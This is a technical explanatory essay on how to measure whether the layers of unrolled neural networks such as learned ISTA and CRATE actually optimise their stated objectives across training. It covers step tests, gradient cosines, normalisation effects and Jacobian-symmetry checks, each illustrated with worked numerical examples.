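# Measuring whether each layer of a trained deep network optimises its stated objective, across training epochs

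## Networks whose layers are designed as optimisation steps

A deep neural network computes its output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, typically multiplies it by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new array, called the layer's representation of the input. In an image classifier, the early representations stay close to the pixels, and the last one is used directly to compute the scores for the possible labels. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers in order.

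Training sets the entries of the matrices, which are the network's weights. The training loss measures how badly the network does on known examples. For classifiers, it is usually cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. For each batch of examples, a training program computes which direction each weight would have to move for the loss to fall, then moves all the weights slightly. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Programs commonly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, for instance after every epoch. These can be used to examine the network at successive points in its training.

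Engineers choose most network architectures largely because they perform well, and nobody can say beforehand what a given layer will do. In a smaller family of networks, each layer is designed to perform one step of an optimisation algorithm. The designers first write down a function of the representation that they want the network to lower or raise, such as the number of bits needed to describe the data or the number of nonzero entries. This function is the stated objective. They then take an algorithm that optimises it by repeating one small step, and make each layer a copy of that step, so that ten layers amount to ten iterations. This is called unrolling, because it lays out the algorithm's loop as a stack of layers, and the result is an unrolled network. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about large language models, describes unrolling as a mainstream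 principle for relating architectures to mathematics, with objectives that range from measures of compression to energy functions.

However, the designers usually leave some or all of the constants in each step to training, and the training loss usually differs from the stated objective. It therefore takes measurements to determine whether the trained network's layers still optimise that objective as derived.

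### Gradient steps and proximal steps

Suppose f is a smooth function of a vector x. Its gradient at x, written ∇f(x), points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so a gradient step moves the other way:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ν∇f(xₖ)

Here k counts the steps and ν is the step size. A step in the right direction can still overshoot, and the safe step size depends on how sharply f bends. Let L be a constant such that the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, prove that if ν is no larger than 1/L, every step lowers f by at least ν/2 times the squared length of the gradient.

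Functions with corners need something else. The important one here is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x, written ‖x‖₁, which has a corner wherever an entry is zero. For such a function h, the proximal step from x goes to the point z that minimises

h(z) + ‖z − x‖² / (2ν)

This is a compromise between making h small and staying near x. When h(x) = α‖x‖₁, it has an exact solution called soft thresholding, written soft(u, θ) with θ = αν. Soft thresholding moves each entry of u towards zero by θ and sets any entry within θ of zero to exactly zero. For example, soft(1.5, 0.5) = 1 and soft(−0.3, 0.5) = 0.

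### One iteration of ISTA, read as a layer

The standard example of unrolling starts from a problem in signal processing. One has a measurement y and a known matrix A, and looks for a vector x with few non-zero entries such that Ax comes close to y. The Lasso turns this into the minimisation of one function:

f(x) = ½‖Ax − y‖² + α‖x‖₁

The squared term is the misfit to the measurement, the other term penalises non-zero entries, and α sets the balance between them. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, takes a gradient step on the misfit and then a proximal step on the penalty:

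xₖ₊₁ = soft(xₖ − νAᵀ(Axₖ − y), αν)

With ν below 1/L, where L is now the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, the Lasso never goes up from one iteration to the next. Melnyk and Neumayer's proof adds up two inequalities. The new point minimises a simplified version of f around the old one, so it does at least as well there as staying put would. And the simplified version can understate the true misfit by at most L/2 times the squared length of the move. Together they give

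f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − (1/(2ν) − L/2) ‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖²

In a scalar example, let A = 1, α = 1 and y = 3, with step size ν = 0.5. Starting from x = 0, ISTA moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, towards the minimiser at 2, and f falls from 4.5 to 3, then 2.625, then about 2.53. With a step size of 3, which breaks the condition, the first step takes x to 6 and f rises to 10.5.

To see the layer in this, multiply out the bracket. The iteration becomes

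xₖ₊₁ = soft(W₁y + W₂xₖ, θ), with W₁ = νAᵀ, W₂ = I − νAᵀA and θ = αν

where I is the identity matrix. That is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, and every term of the algorithm has a place in it.

| Term in ISTA | Role in the algorithm | Part of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| νAᵀy | pulls the estimate towards the measurement | matrix W₁, applied to the input y, which every layer receives afresh |
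| xₖ − νAᵀAxₖ | the old estimate, less what it already accounts for | matrix W₂, applied to the previous representation |
| soft( · , αν) | proximal step on the penalty | nonlinearity with threshold θ |

If the entries of x must also be non-negative, soft thresholding becomes subtracting θ and replacing negative results with zero. This is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard nonlinearity in ordinary networks, with θ as a bias. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) uses this non-negative version for one half of each layer in CRATE. CRATE is the paper's counterpart to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

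### From a fixed algorithm to a trained network

A stack of layers that runs ISTA computes the same result as the loop, so the gain comes from learning W₁, W₂ and θ instead of setting them by formula. Gregor and LeCun introduced this idea in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010). Sparse coding is the Lasso problem with a dictionary of basis vectors as the matrix A. Its solutions make good visual features, but solving it afresh for each input was too slow for real-time recognition, so they trained a network to predict the solution. According to LeCun's NYU page, a simpler encoder (a linear map followed by a sigmoid) generally failed to predict sparse codes, so they built one that follows ISTA. They reported that a second network, unrolled from coordinate descent, matched that algorithm's approximation error with a tenth of the computation.

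In the form of learned ISTA that later work mostly uses, each layer has its own W₁, W₂ and θ. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, ran experiments with 250 measurements, 500 unknowns and 16 layers. A learned network of this size has about six million parameters, whereas ISTA has two to choose on the same problem, α and ν.

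An unrolled network thus involves two optimisations. During a forward pass, the weights are fixed and the representation changes from layer to layer, improving the stated objective if the network works as designed. During training, the weights change from epoch to epoch and the training loss falls. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction for CRATE, between forward "optimization" and backward "learning". The guarantee for ISTA applies only to the forward pass and does not cover weights trained to lower a different function.

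### Three things called "the objective"

Papers on the subject use the word "objective" loosely, and at least three different functions go by it.

The stated objective is the function from which the designers derived the layer. For learned ISTA, it is the Lasso objective. It can be computed at any layer, even if it does not appear in the training program.

A local loss is a loss computed at a layer's own output and used to set that layer's weights. Learned ISTA often has something similar for part of its training. Melnyk and Neumayer recommend adding layers one at a time, training each new layer with the earlier ones frozen and then training all of them together before adding the next. The newest layer is also the last, so the loss applies directly to its output. Each layer has therefore been trained directly to produce a good answer at its own depth, unlike a middle layer in a network trained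 all at once.

Another quantity to track is the global training loss, computed at intermediate layers. Chen and colleagues define this loss as the squared distance between the last layer's output and the true signal x that generated the measurement, and they plot the same distance for the interior layers' outputs. Because they also trained in stages, this quantity is closely related to the local loss in their experiments. For a classifier, the analogous quantity would be the cross-entropy of label predictions made from an intermediate representation.

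One of these functions can fall steadily while another rises, even in the single-number example. Suppose the measurement y = 3 has no noise, so that with A = 1 the true signal is also 3. The Lasso has its minimum at 2, because the penalty pulls the answer towards zero. A layer that moves the estimate from 2 to 3 removes the whole recovery error but raises the Lasso from 2.5 to 3. Melnyk and Neumayer point out that the minimiser of the Lasso is usually not the signal to be recovered. A network trained well on recovery should therefore end above the minimum of its stated objective, and falling recovery error is no evidence that its layers perform Lasso steps.

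How closely the training loss matches the stated objective varies between networks. Gregor and LeCun trained their original network to output the sparse code that minimises the stated objective, so the two functions have the same minimiser, though a step that reduces one need not reduce the other. Chen and colleagues trained their networks to recover the true signal, which is further from the stated objective. Gregor and LeCun also noted that their predictor can be built into a larger recognition system and trained jointly with it, in which case the stated objective may play no part in training.

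### Why a trained layer may no longer be a step on its objective

ISTA's guarantee depends on three conditions that free weights need not meet. The step size must stay below a limit, the matrices W₁ and W₂ must come from the same A, and all the layers must share that A and the same α. If the layers don't share them, successive layers take steps on different functions, and there is no single quantity for the stack to lower. Melnyk and Neumayer acknowledge this, writing that with separate parameters for each update "we lose the interpretability as actual optimization of a fixed loss" in exchange for a better algorithm for the task.

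Yu and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that each layer of CRATE needs its own parameters because each receives differently distributed data, and that these parameters serve as a model of the data arriving at that layer. They expect training on many kinds of task and loss to fit these models well enough that every layer keeps its role. This may well be true of particular networks, but it doesn't follow in general, because training on labels fits the parameters to predict the labels, and the parameters that do this best need not be the ones that best describe the data.

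Suppose a layer is derived to sparsify its input but trained only to classify. Take the one-number Lasso again, with A = 1, α = 1 and ν = 0.5, which gives W₁ = 0.5, W₂ = 0.5 and θ = 0.5. The inputs come from two classes, one with y = 0.4 and the other with y = −0.4. Both values are smaller in magnitude than α, so the minimiser of the Lasso is 0 for both classes, and a layer that starts from 0 and follows its derivation exactly stays there. It sparsifies perfectly but removes the difference between the classes. A classifier that applies the logistic function to this output gives each class a probability of 0.5, for a cross-entropy of 0.69.

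If W₁ is changed to 5 and θ to 0, the layer outputs 2 for one class and −2 for the other. The training loss, cross-entropy, falls sharply to 0.13, but the stated objective rises from 0.08 to 3.28. The layer no longer sets anything to zero, although its formula and code are still those of an ISTA iteration.

In this example, the new layer is still an ISTA step, but for a different Lasso. The constants A = 0.1, ν = 50 and α = 0 reproduce the new weights exactly, and the layer lowers the function they define from 0.08 to 0.02. But setting α to zero removes the sparsity penalty, which was the point of the design. For longer vectors, usually no choice of constants reproduces the trained weights, because I − νAᵀA is always symmetric and has to be consistent with W₁, while free training doesn't make W₂ meet either condition. Testing whether a trained layer lowers its objective therefore requires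 first deciding whether to define that objective with the designers' constants or with those implied by the trained weights.

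## Computing the objective at every layer and every epoch

For learned ISTA, one can keep the designers' A and α and evaluate the same Lasso objective at every layer. But CRATE's objective contains a set of subspaces that are learned during training, so any measurement has to take them from the trained weights.

CRATE cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. Let Z be the matrix whose N columns are the tokens, each with d entries. The coding rate estimates how long a code has to be to store the tokens to a precision ε:

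R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(Nε²)) ZᵀZ) = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + dσᵢ²/(Nε²))

The σᵢ are the singular values of Z, which measure how far the tokens spread along each of several perpendicular directions. Tokens of the same length take more space to store when they point in many directions than when they all lie along one line.

The objective also contains the coding rate within K subspaces of p dimensions each. If the columns of Uₖ form a basis of the k-th subspace, then UₖᵀZ holds the tokens' coordinates in that subspace, and

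Rᶜ(Z; U) = Σₖ R(UₖᵀZ)

with p taking the place of d in each term. Sparse rate reduction, CRATE's stated objective, is R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀, where ‖Z‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries and λ is a weight. The network is supposed to raise it. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, reverse the sign so that lower is better, which gives the SRR measure, λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R. Of its three terms, only Rᶜ contains learned parameters.

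### The layer-by-epoch table

J stands for any stated objective, written so that lower values are better. Zₗ is the output of layer l, and Jₗ is J with the parameters of layer l filled in.

1. Choose a sample of inputs and keep it fixed, with random cropping and dropout switched off.
2. Save a checkpoint before the first weight update, and more after chosen epochs.
3. Load each checkpoint in turn, run the sample through it, and record the representation at every layer.
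4. Evaluate J on each representation, using the parameters that the same layer has at the same checkpoint.
5. Enter the values in a table with one row per layer and one column per checkpoint.

A column of this table is the objective curve of one checkpoint. A row is the history of one layer during training.

CRATE's layers end in a ReLU, so even an untrained network's representations contain zeros. Without the untrained column, an analyst could easily mistake this effect of the architecture for an effect of training. Both CRATE studies include the column.

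Evaluating J for 1,000 images at twelve layers and ten checkpoints takes 120,000 evaluations, which is manageable. The determinant in the coding rate is the same whether it is computed from ZᵀZ or ZZᵀ, so one can always use the smaller matrix. For 196 tokens in a 64-dimensional subspace, that matrix is 64 by 64 instead of 196 by 196. Hu and colleagues found it too inefficient to compute these terms for every layer inside the training loop, but measuring saved checkpoints requires no gradients with respect to the weights and is done only once.

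### Separating the step from the change of parameters

Two neighbouring cells in a column hold the values of two different functions. Layer l+1 has its own subspaces, so going down one row changes the representation and also the function that scores it. Adding and subtracting Jₗ₊₁(Zₗ) pulls the two changes apart:

Jₗ₊₁(Zₗ₊₁) − Jₗ(Zₗ) = [Jₗ₊₁(Zₗ₊₁) − Jₗ₊₁(Zₗ)] + [Jₗ₊₁(Zₗ) − Jₗ(Zₗ)]

The left side is the change in the objective curve. The first bracket is the step test, which compares the objective's value before and after layer l+1, using that layer's parameters both times. The second bracket is the change in value when the representation is fixed and only the parameters change.

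Suppose Jₗ(Zₗ) is 10. Switching to the parameters of layer l+1 while keeping the representation Zₗ fixed lowers the value to 7, and applying the layer then raises it to 8. The curve falls by 2 because the change of parameters lowers the objective by 3 and the layer's step raises it by only 1. Anyone looking only at the curve would wrongly conclude that the layer lowers its objective.

The coding rate Rᶜ can appear to fall from one layer to the next even when the later layer increases it, because each layer's value is computed with that layer's own subspaces. A small example has a single token, (3, 1), and a single one-dimensional subspace at each layer, with ε chosen so that p/(Nε²) = 1. If layer l's subspace is the horizontal axis, Rᶜ is ½ log(1 + 9) = 1.15. If layer l+1's subspace is the vertical axis, the same token scores ½ log(1 + 1) = 0.35. If layer l+1 then lengthens the vertical coordinate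 from 1 to 1.5, which is the opposite of compression, the score rises to 0.59, but the curve across layers still shows a fall from 1.15 to 0.59.

A negative second bracket can mean that training has fitted the subspaces of layer l+1 more closely to the tokens than those of layer l, as Yu and colleagues intend, so it isn't necessarily an artefact. But that improvement is a result of training, whereas the claim that a layer performs an optimisation step concerns the first bracket.

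One could also split the difference in the other order, first moving the representation under the parameters of layer l and then changing the parameters. The two bracketed terms would then generally have different values. The order used here is the right one for testing the design, because the designers derived layer l+1 as a step on Jₗ₊₁ and made no claim about its effect on Jₗ.

For a term without learned parameters, such as the number of non-zero entries, the second bracket is zero and the curve is already a step test. For a learned ISTA network, evaluating the Lasso with the designers' constants throughout has the same effect. The objective curve starts at the first layer's output, so it can't show what that layer did, but a step test can compare the layer's output with its input.

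Both CRATE studies plot objective curves for their trained networks, and Hu and colleagues add a step test for attention layers with random weights.

The same mixing occurs along a row. Between two epochs, training changes layer l's subspaces, the weights the layer acts with, and the weights of all the earlier layers that produce its input. Scoring both epochs with one epoch's subspaces doesn't solve this. If training rotated the tokens and the subspaces together, Rᶜ would not change, yet scoring the new tokens against the old subspaces could show a large change. Running the step test separately at each checkpoint is safer. Its sign then has the same meaning at every epoch, though its size still refers to a different function each time.

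### Level and drop

"Training improves the objective" can mean two things, and the table can support one while contradicting the other. In this made-up example, lower is better:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Layer 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Layer 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Drop from layer 1 to layer 3 | 4 | 7 |

The objective's level is higher at every layer of the trained network than in the untrained one, so by this measure training has made each representation worse. But the value falls by 7 across the trained layers and by only 4 across the untrained ones. Levels are the right comparison for judging whether the final representation is compact and sparse. Judging whether the layers reduce the objective requires looking at the drops and then at step tests, because a drop can come from the change of parameters.

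A drop may also be larger only because the values are larger. Multiplying the untrained column by 1.5 gives 15, 12, 9, with a drop of 6. Most of the trained network's advantage would then be due to scale. The trained value falls by 47% and the untrained one by 40%, a much smaller difference than between drops of 7 and 4. But dividing by the starting value only makes sense for an objective that stays positive and has a meaningful zero. The SRR measure subtracts R and can be negative, so percentages of it mean little.

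### The direction of the update

A step test gives the size of the change in J but ignores whatever else the layer did to the representation. For that one needs the direction of the update. Write Δ = Zₗ₊₁ − Zₗ, treat it as one long vector, and compare it with the negative gradient of the objective at the layer's input:

cos = −⟨Δ, ∇Jₗ₊₁(Zₗ)⟩ / (‖Δ‖ ‖∇Jₗ₊₁(Zₗ)‖)

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. A cosine of 1 means that the layer moved exactly in the direction of steepest descent, 0 that it moved sideways, and −1 that it moved straight uphill. The link to the step test is a Taylor expansion:

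Jₗ₊₁(Zₗ + Δ) = Jₗ₊₁(Zₗ) − cos · ‖Δ‖ · ‖∇Jₗ₊₁(Zₗ)‖ + terms of order ‖Δ‖²

When the update is small and the cosine is not close to zero, the sign of the cosine determines whether the objective falls. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues used this expansion in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) to study residual networks, image classifiers in which each block adds its output to its input. They had no stated objective to test, so they used the gradient of the training loss. They also left out the minus sign, so a negative cosine in their plots means descent.

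They also report the length of the update divided by the length of the input. This ratio is necessary because the expansion is of little use for large updates, and in some of their networks the first block produced an update up to twice as long as its input.

Two updates from the point (1, 0) on the function J(x, y) = ½(x² + y²) show why the cosine and the value of J should be reported together. The update (−0.1, 0.3) lowers J from 0.5 to 0.45, but its cosine with the negative gradient is only 0.32, because most of the movement is perpendicular to the gradient. The update (−3, 0) has a cosine of exactly 1, but it overshoots the minimum and raises J to 2.

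In a space with n dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 1/√n with any fixed vector. For 196 tokens of 384 entries, n is 75,264 and the typical value is 0.004. A measured cosine of 0.05 would be far above chance, but the component along the gradient would make up only 5% of the update's length. A moderate cosine doesn't refute optimisation, because many good algorithms depart from the gradient on purpose, for instance to allow for differences in curvature, and a proximal step isn't a plain gradient step.

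The cosine can't be computed for the sparsity term, because the number of non-zero entries changes only in jumps and its gradient is therefore zero or undefined. One can compute the cosine for the coding-rate terms alone, or replace the count with ‖Z‖₁, which is differentiable where no entry of Z is zero. The results should state which option was used.

### Vector length and normalisation

The coding rate depends on how long the tokens are. A direction with dσ²/(Nε²) = 1 contributes ½ log 2 = 0.35, and doubling the length of every token raises this to ½ log 5 = 0.80. When tokens are already long, each doubling adds about 0.69 per direction. Halving ε has the same effect as doubling the length of every token, so a coding rate reported without its ε can't be compared with other coding rates.

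Scaling the tokens changes R and Rᶜ by different amounts. A small experiment by Hu and colleagues used 196 tokens of 384 entries and six subspaces of 64 dimensions. At these sizes, Z has at most 196 non-zero singular values, but its six projections can have 384 between them. When the tokens are long, doubling them adds about 136 to R and 266 to Rᶜ. The SRR measure therefore rises by about 130, although no token has changed direction and no entry has become zero or non-zero.

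Shrinking creates the opposite problem, because a layer that multiplied every token by 0.9 would lower Rᶜ whatever its subspaces were. It would pass a step test on Rᶜ without bringing any token closer to a subspace, and its update would have a positive cosine with the negative gradient of Rᶜ. Repeating the test with the tokens rescaled to a common length before and after the layer shows whether their arrangement has improved. The test without rescaling checks the derivation as written.

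Layer normalisation complicates the choice. It subtracts the mean of each token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Before the learned scale and offset, a token of 384 entries has a length of √384, or about 19.6. Yu and colleagues assume tokens of length 1 in their derivation. They note that this assumption corresponds to the network at initialisation, because the scale and offset are trainable.

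In their pseudocode, the attention half of each layer computes its output from normalised tokens and adds it to the unnormalised ones. The "before" value in a step test could therefore be computed from either set, and the results may differ. In their experiments on generalisation, Hu and colleagues trained with layer normalisation and removed it to evaluate their measures. Without normalisation, the later layers of a trained network receive inputs on a scale that never occurred in training, so the resulting values describe a modified network.

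### Separate terms, sums and weights

Yu and colleagues report two terms separately, Rᶜ and the share of non-zero entries, while Hu and colleagues report the full sum. Reporting terms separately shows which part of the objective a layer improves, but these two omit R, which is meant to keep the tokens diverse. A network that mapped every token to zero would get a perfect score on both. In the full sum, the loss of R would cancel the gain in Rᶜ.

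The sum also depends on λ. Suppose the coding-rate terms together rise by 40 from one layer to the next, while 500 entries become zero. For these same representations, the sum falls by 10 with λ = 0.1 and rises by 15 with λ = 0.05.

If ‖Z‖₀ is a raw count, the sparsity term can dominate changes in the sum. A matrix of 384 by 196 has 75,264 entries, so with λ at 0.1, the value Hu and colleagues chose, a fall of one percentage point in the non-zero share lowers the sum by about 75. That is more than half of the 130 that came from doubling every token. A smooth fall in the sum may then come mostly from the count, even if the coding rates follow a different pattern. Plotting the three terms next to the sum, and repeating the sum for a few values of λ, takes almost no extra work once the table exists.

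Another mismatch is that the measure counts nonzero entries, while CRATE's ISTA step penalises ‖Z‖₁. That step can shrink entries of 1.5 and 2 to 1 and 1.5, which lowers ‖Z‖₁ by 1 but leaves the count unchanged. A layer can therefore do what it was derived to do without lowering the count.

### Where in the layer, and on which inputs

A CRATE layer applies attention for compression and then ISTA for sparsity, and one can measure J after each half or only at the end of the layer. If attention raises J by 2 and ISTA lowers it by 5, the whole layer passes the step test by 3, even though attention moved J in the wrong direction. Measuring J at the midpoint as well, with the same parameters, shows the two changes separately.

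Yu and colleagues measure Rᶜ after the attention half of each layer and sparsity after the ISTA half. Each term is therefore measured right after the operation meant to improve it, but an ISTA half-step, a change of subspaces and an attention half-step still separate each measurement of Rᶜ from the next. Hu and colleagues evaluate the sum of the two terms on the output of the whole layer.

The result also depends on the number of inputs and how they are combined. Yu and colleagues compute each term image by image and average over 1,000 images. Pooling the tokens of all images into one matrix would measure something different. For example, two images might have tokens of length 1, with the first image's tokens all along one axis and the second's all along another. If d/ε² is 8, each image has a coding rate of ½ log 9 = 1.10, so the average is also 1.10. The pooled tokens span two directions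 and have a coding rate of log 5 = 1.61. A network could compress every image well and still spread different images far apart, and the high pooled coding rate would then look like poor compression.

J can also fall on average while rising for most inputs. For example, if a layer raises J by 1 for 60 images out of 100 and lowers it by 4 for the other 40, the average falls by 1. It is therefore useful to report the share of inputs for which J falls as well as the mean. Averaging over more images reduces sampling error, but it doesn't measure the variation between training runs that start from different random weights. Measuring that requires training the network several times and filling in a table for each run.

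Finally, the inputs may come from the training set or from held-out data. Hu and colleagues used the training set, and Yu and colleagues used both training and validation images. Training has fitted the parameters to the training images, so a decline in the objective on them might not carry over to new images. Other quantities can differ between the two sets. In one residual network, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the training loss fell steadily across the last layers while the test loss rose after the final block.

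### A reporting checklist

- The formula for J, with the values of ε and λ and the source of every other parameter in it.
- Each term on its own, as well as the sum.
- Levels and drops for the untrained network and for every checkpoint.
- A step test for each layer, or each half-layer, together with the change due to parameters.
- The cosine, with its sign convention and the ratio of update length to input length.
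- The typical token length at each layer, and whether the measurement comes before or after normalisation.
- The number of inputs, whether they are training or held-out data, and the share for which the step lowers J.
- The number of training runs and the spread between them.

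## What a falling curve confirms and what it does not

Suppose a trained network's objective falls from each layer to the next. The usual inference from this is:

1. The value of the stated objective falls at every layer.
2. A layer that optimises the objective would make its value fall.
3. Therefore, the layers optimise the objective.

A falling curve doesn't prove that a layer optimises its stated objective, because something else could also make the value fall. It can still be evidence of optimisation, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the value falls in layers that don't optimise the objective. If 9 in 10 optimising layers showed a fall, and so did 6 in 10 of the others, a fall would multiply the odds that a layer optimises by only 1.5, while a rise would divide them by 4.

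The layers of one network aren't independent trials, so if the objective falls at all twelve layers from a common cause, that is little more evidence than a fall at one. For example, if every layer shortens the tokens by 10%, for whatever reason, then every layer will lower any function that grows with token length.

Premise 1 needs a step test, because an objective curve can fall just because the parameters change between layers. The conclusion depends on what "optimises" means. If it means only that the layer lowers the objective's value on the inputs tested, passing the step test establishes it. Designers usually also claim that the layer approximately performs the gradient or proximal step from which they derived it, and that this explains what the trained network does.

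### Some function falls along any sequence

The numbers 0, 3, 1, 2 don't seem to be heading anywhere. But the function

J(x) = (2x³ − 3x² − 11x + 18) / 6

takes the values 3, 2, 1, 0 along them, a perfectly steady fall.

For any finite sequence of distinct representations Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_L, we can construct a smooth function that falls by exactly 1 per layer. We choose a radius smaller than half the distance between the closest two representations, and place around each Zₗ a smooth dip of depth l that flattens out to zero at that radius. The function then equals −l at layer l. The construction works equally well for a network with random weights, or for a thousand images at once, as long as no two of the representations coincide.

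That some function falls is therefore no evidence about the network. A fall becomes evidence when the designers wrote the function down first and it could have failed to fall. The constructed function can also be detected by testing it on new images, where it would almost certainly not fall because it is flat outside its dips. Nobody proposes an objective this arbitrary, but choosing λ, ε or the treatment of normalisation after seeing the curves is a milder form of the same problem, and fitting subspaces to the training images adds some of the same flexibility.

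The representations have to be distinct because no function can fall at every step around a loop. A strict fall in one fixed function therefore rules out cycles in a network that applies the same layer repeatedly. This is informative because, as Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, a general system of differential equations can cycle or behave chaotically, whereas networks with an energy function form a special subclass in which the energy never increases. But a strict fall doesn't identify the function the network was designed to lower, because the same process can lower several natural functions at once. Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* gives the example of heat spreading through a body whose edges stay at zero temperature. Both the total squared temperature and the total squared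 slope of the temperature fall.

### Lowering a function without taking gradient steps on it

Let the representation be a point x in the plane and the stated objective J(x) = ½‖x‖², whose gradient at x is x itself. Every layer rotates the point by 60 degrees about the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.9. As a matrix acting on x, the layer is

M = [ 0.45  −0.78 ; 0.78  0.45 ]

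with the semicolon separating the rows. Each layer multiplies ‖x‖² by 0.81, so J falls every time, from every starting point other than the origin, and the parameters never change. From (1, 0), the update is (−0.55, 0.78), which has length 0.95. Steepest descent points along (−1, 0), so the cosine with the negative gradient is 0.55/0.95, or about 0.58. Applying the same rotation to successive pairs of coordinates gives 0.58 in any even number of dimensions. With 75,264 dimensions, where a random direction typically scores 0.004, this would look like strong confirmation.

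Yet the layer isn't a gradient step on any smooth function. If it were a step of size ν on some f, the update would equal −ν∇f(x) everywhere. On the unit circle, the update always has an anticlockwise component of 0.78 along the circle, so f would fall by about 4.9/ν over one anticlockwise lap. This is impossible because the lap ends where it started, and f has only one value there.

Whether a map is the gradient of a function depends on its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives whose entry (i, j) measures how fast output i changes with input j. If the map is the gradient of a twice continuously differentiable function f, that entry is ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, and the matrix is symmetric because the order of differentiation makes no difference. Conversely, on a region without holes, a smooth map whose Jacobian is symmetric everywhere is the gradient of some function. In the rotation example, the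 Jacobian of the update is M − I. Its off-diagonal entries are −0.78 and 0.78, so it is not symmetric and the update is not a gradient. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, draw the same distinction for network layers in general. If a layer is a gradient step on an energy, its fixed points are the energy's stationary points, but a general layer has no such energy.

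Calling the layer a proximal step doesn't show that it optimises its stated objective. *A characterization of proximity operators* (2018) proves that a smooth map on a convex region is the proximal step of some function only if its Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

### A practical case from image restoration

A denoiser is a program that removes noise from an image. Romano, Elad and Milanfar proposed regularization by denoising (RED), which turns any denoiser D into the penalty ½xᵀ(x − D(x)). RED restores a blurred or noisy image x by lowering the sum of this penalty and a misfit term. Their algorithms used x − D(x) as the penalty's gradient and worked very well. But Reehorst and Schniter (2018) showed in *Regularization by Denoising* that if D's Jacobian is not symmetric, x − D(x) is not the gradient of this or any other penalty.

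Reehorst and Schniter then measured the Jacobian's asymmetry on 17 image patches, as the squared size of the difference between the Jacobian and its transpose, divided by the squared size of the Jacobian. This ratio is 0 for a symmetric matrix and at most 4. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, scored 1.50. Two trained denoisers, TNRD and DnCNN, scored 0.038 and 0.017. They also ran RED's steepest-descent algorithm with the median filter and plotted the cost function. The algorithm approached the intended fixed point, but the cost function it was supposed to minimise did not decrease, so minimising that function does not explain why the algorithm worked.

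Their results also show that a symmetric Jacobian doesn't guarantee that an update follows the gradient of the stated objective. A denoiser D that soft-thresholds wavelet coefficients has a symmetric Jacobian, so x − D(x) is the gradient of some function. But this update differed from the true gradient of RED's penalty by a relative squared error of 0.38, because the penalty's derivation also requires a condition on how D responds to rescaled images, which this denoiser doesn't meet. It is therefore still necessary to compare the update with the gradient of the stated objective.

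### Measuring symmetry in a large network

For a representation with 75,264 entries, the Jacobian has about 5.7 billion entries. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) uses a method that avoids computing the full Jacobian. The networks in that paper approximate the gradient of a log-probability, so their Jacobians should be symmetric. Any square matrix G is the sum of a symmetric part, (G + Gᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (G − Gᵀ)/2. For a vector v of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Gv‖² is the sum of the squared entries of G, and the average of ‖(Gv − Gᵀv)/2‖² is the same sum for the antisymmetric part. Automatic differentiation computes Gv and Gᵀv without forming G, so a modest number of random vectors gives an estimate of the antisymmetric share.

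In those networks, the share was orders of magnitude below the value for a large matrix of independent random entries, which is about one half, but orders of magnitude above the floor for a true gradient field. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026) cites a proof by Saremi that networks without a built-in constraint generically can't represent exact gradients, so the share can be small but shouldn't be expected to reach exactly zero.

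When a layer adds a small update to its input, the measurement should use the Jacobian of the update alone. The Jacobian of the whole layer is the identity plus a small term, and the identity hides the update's asymmetry. For example, suppose a layer with two-dimensional input adds 0.01 times that input rotated by 90 degrees. The update is pure rotation, so its antisymmetric share is 1, but the share for the whole layer is only about 0.0001.

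The opposite error is to reject a layer that follows its derivation exactly, which can happen when the layer combines two kinds of step. In an ISTA layer, the gradient step has the symmetric Jacobian W₂ = I − νAᵀA, and soft thresholding then sets some entries to zero. If W₂ is [ 0.5  −0.2 ; −0.2  0.5 ] and the threshold removes the second entry, the Jacobian of the whole layer is [ 0.5  −0.2 ; 0  0 ], which isn't symmetric. The two steps need separate tests because each has a symmetric Jacobian but their combination may not.

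### Gradient descent in another geometry

One could defend the rotation by arguing that the gradient depends on how distance is measured. Many good optimisers multiply the gradient by a positive definite matrix, which amounts to changing that measure. *NRGPT* (2025), a language model design that works by lowering an energy, uses an update that differs from plain gradient descent but provably lowers the energy under certain conditions.

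This reply can be extended to cover almost any case. Fašangová, Bárta and Chill (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function*, proved that if a system described by a differential equation strictly lowers some function whenever it moves, it is gradient descent on that function for a suitable measure of distance, which may vary from place to place. Bárta later extended the theorem to infinite-dimensional systems and noted that the suitable measure isn't unique. Layers take finite steps, so the theorem applies only by analogy. But it shows that the claim "gradient descent in some geometry" adds nothing to the observation that the value falls if the geometry is chosen afterwards. The claim is informative if the designers fix the geometry in advance.

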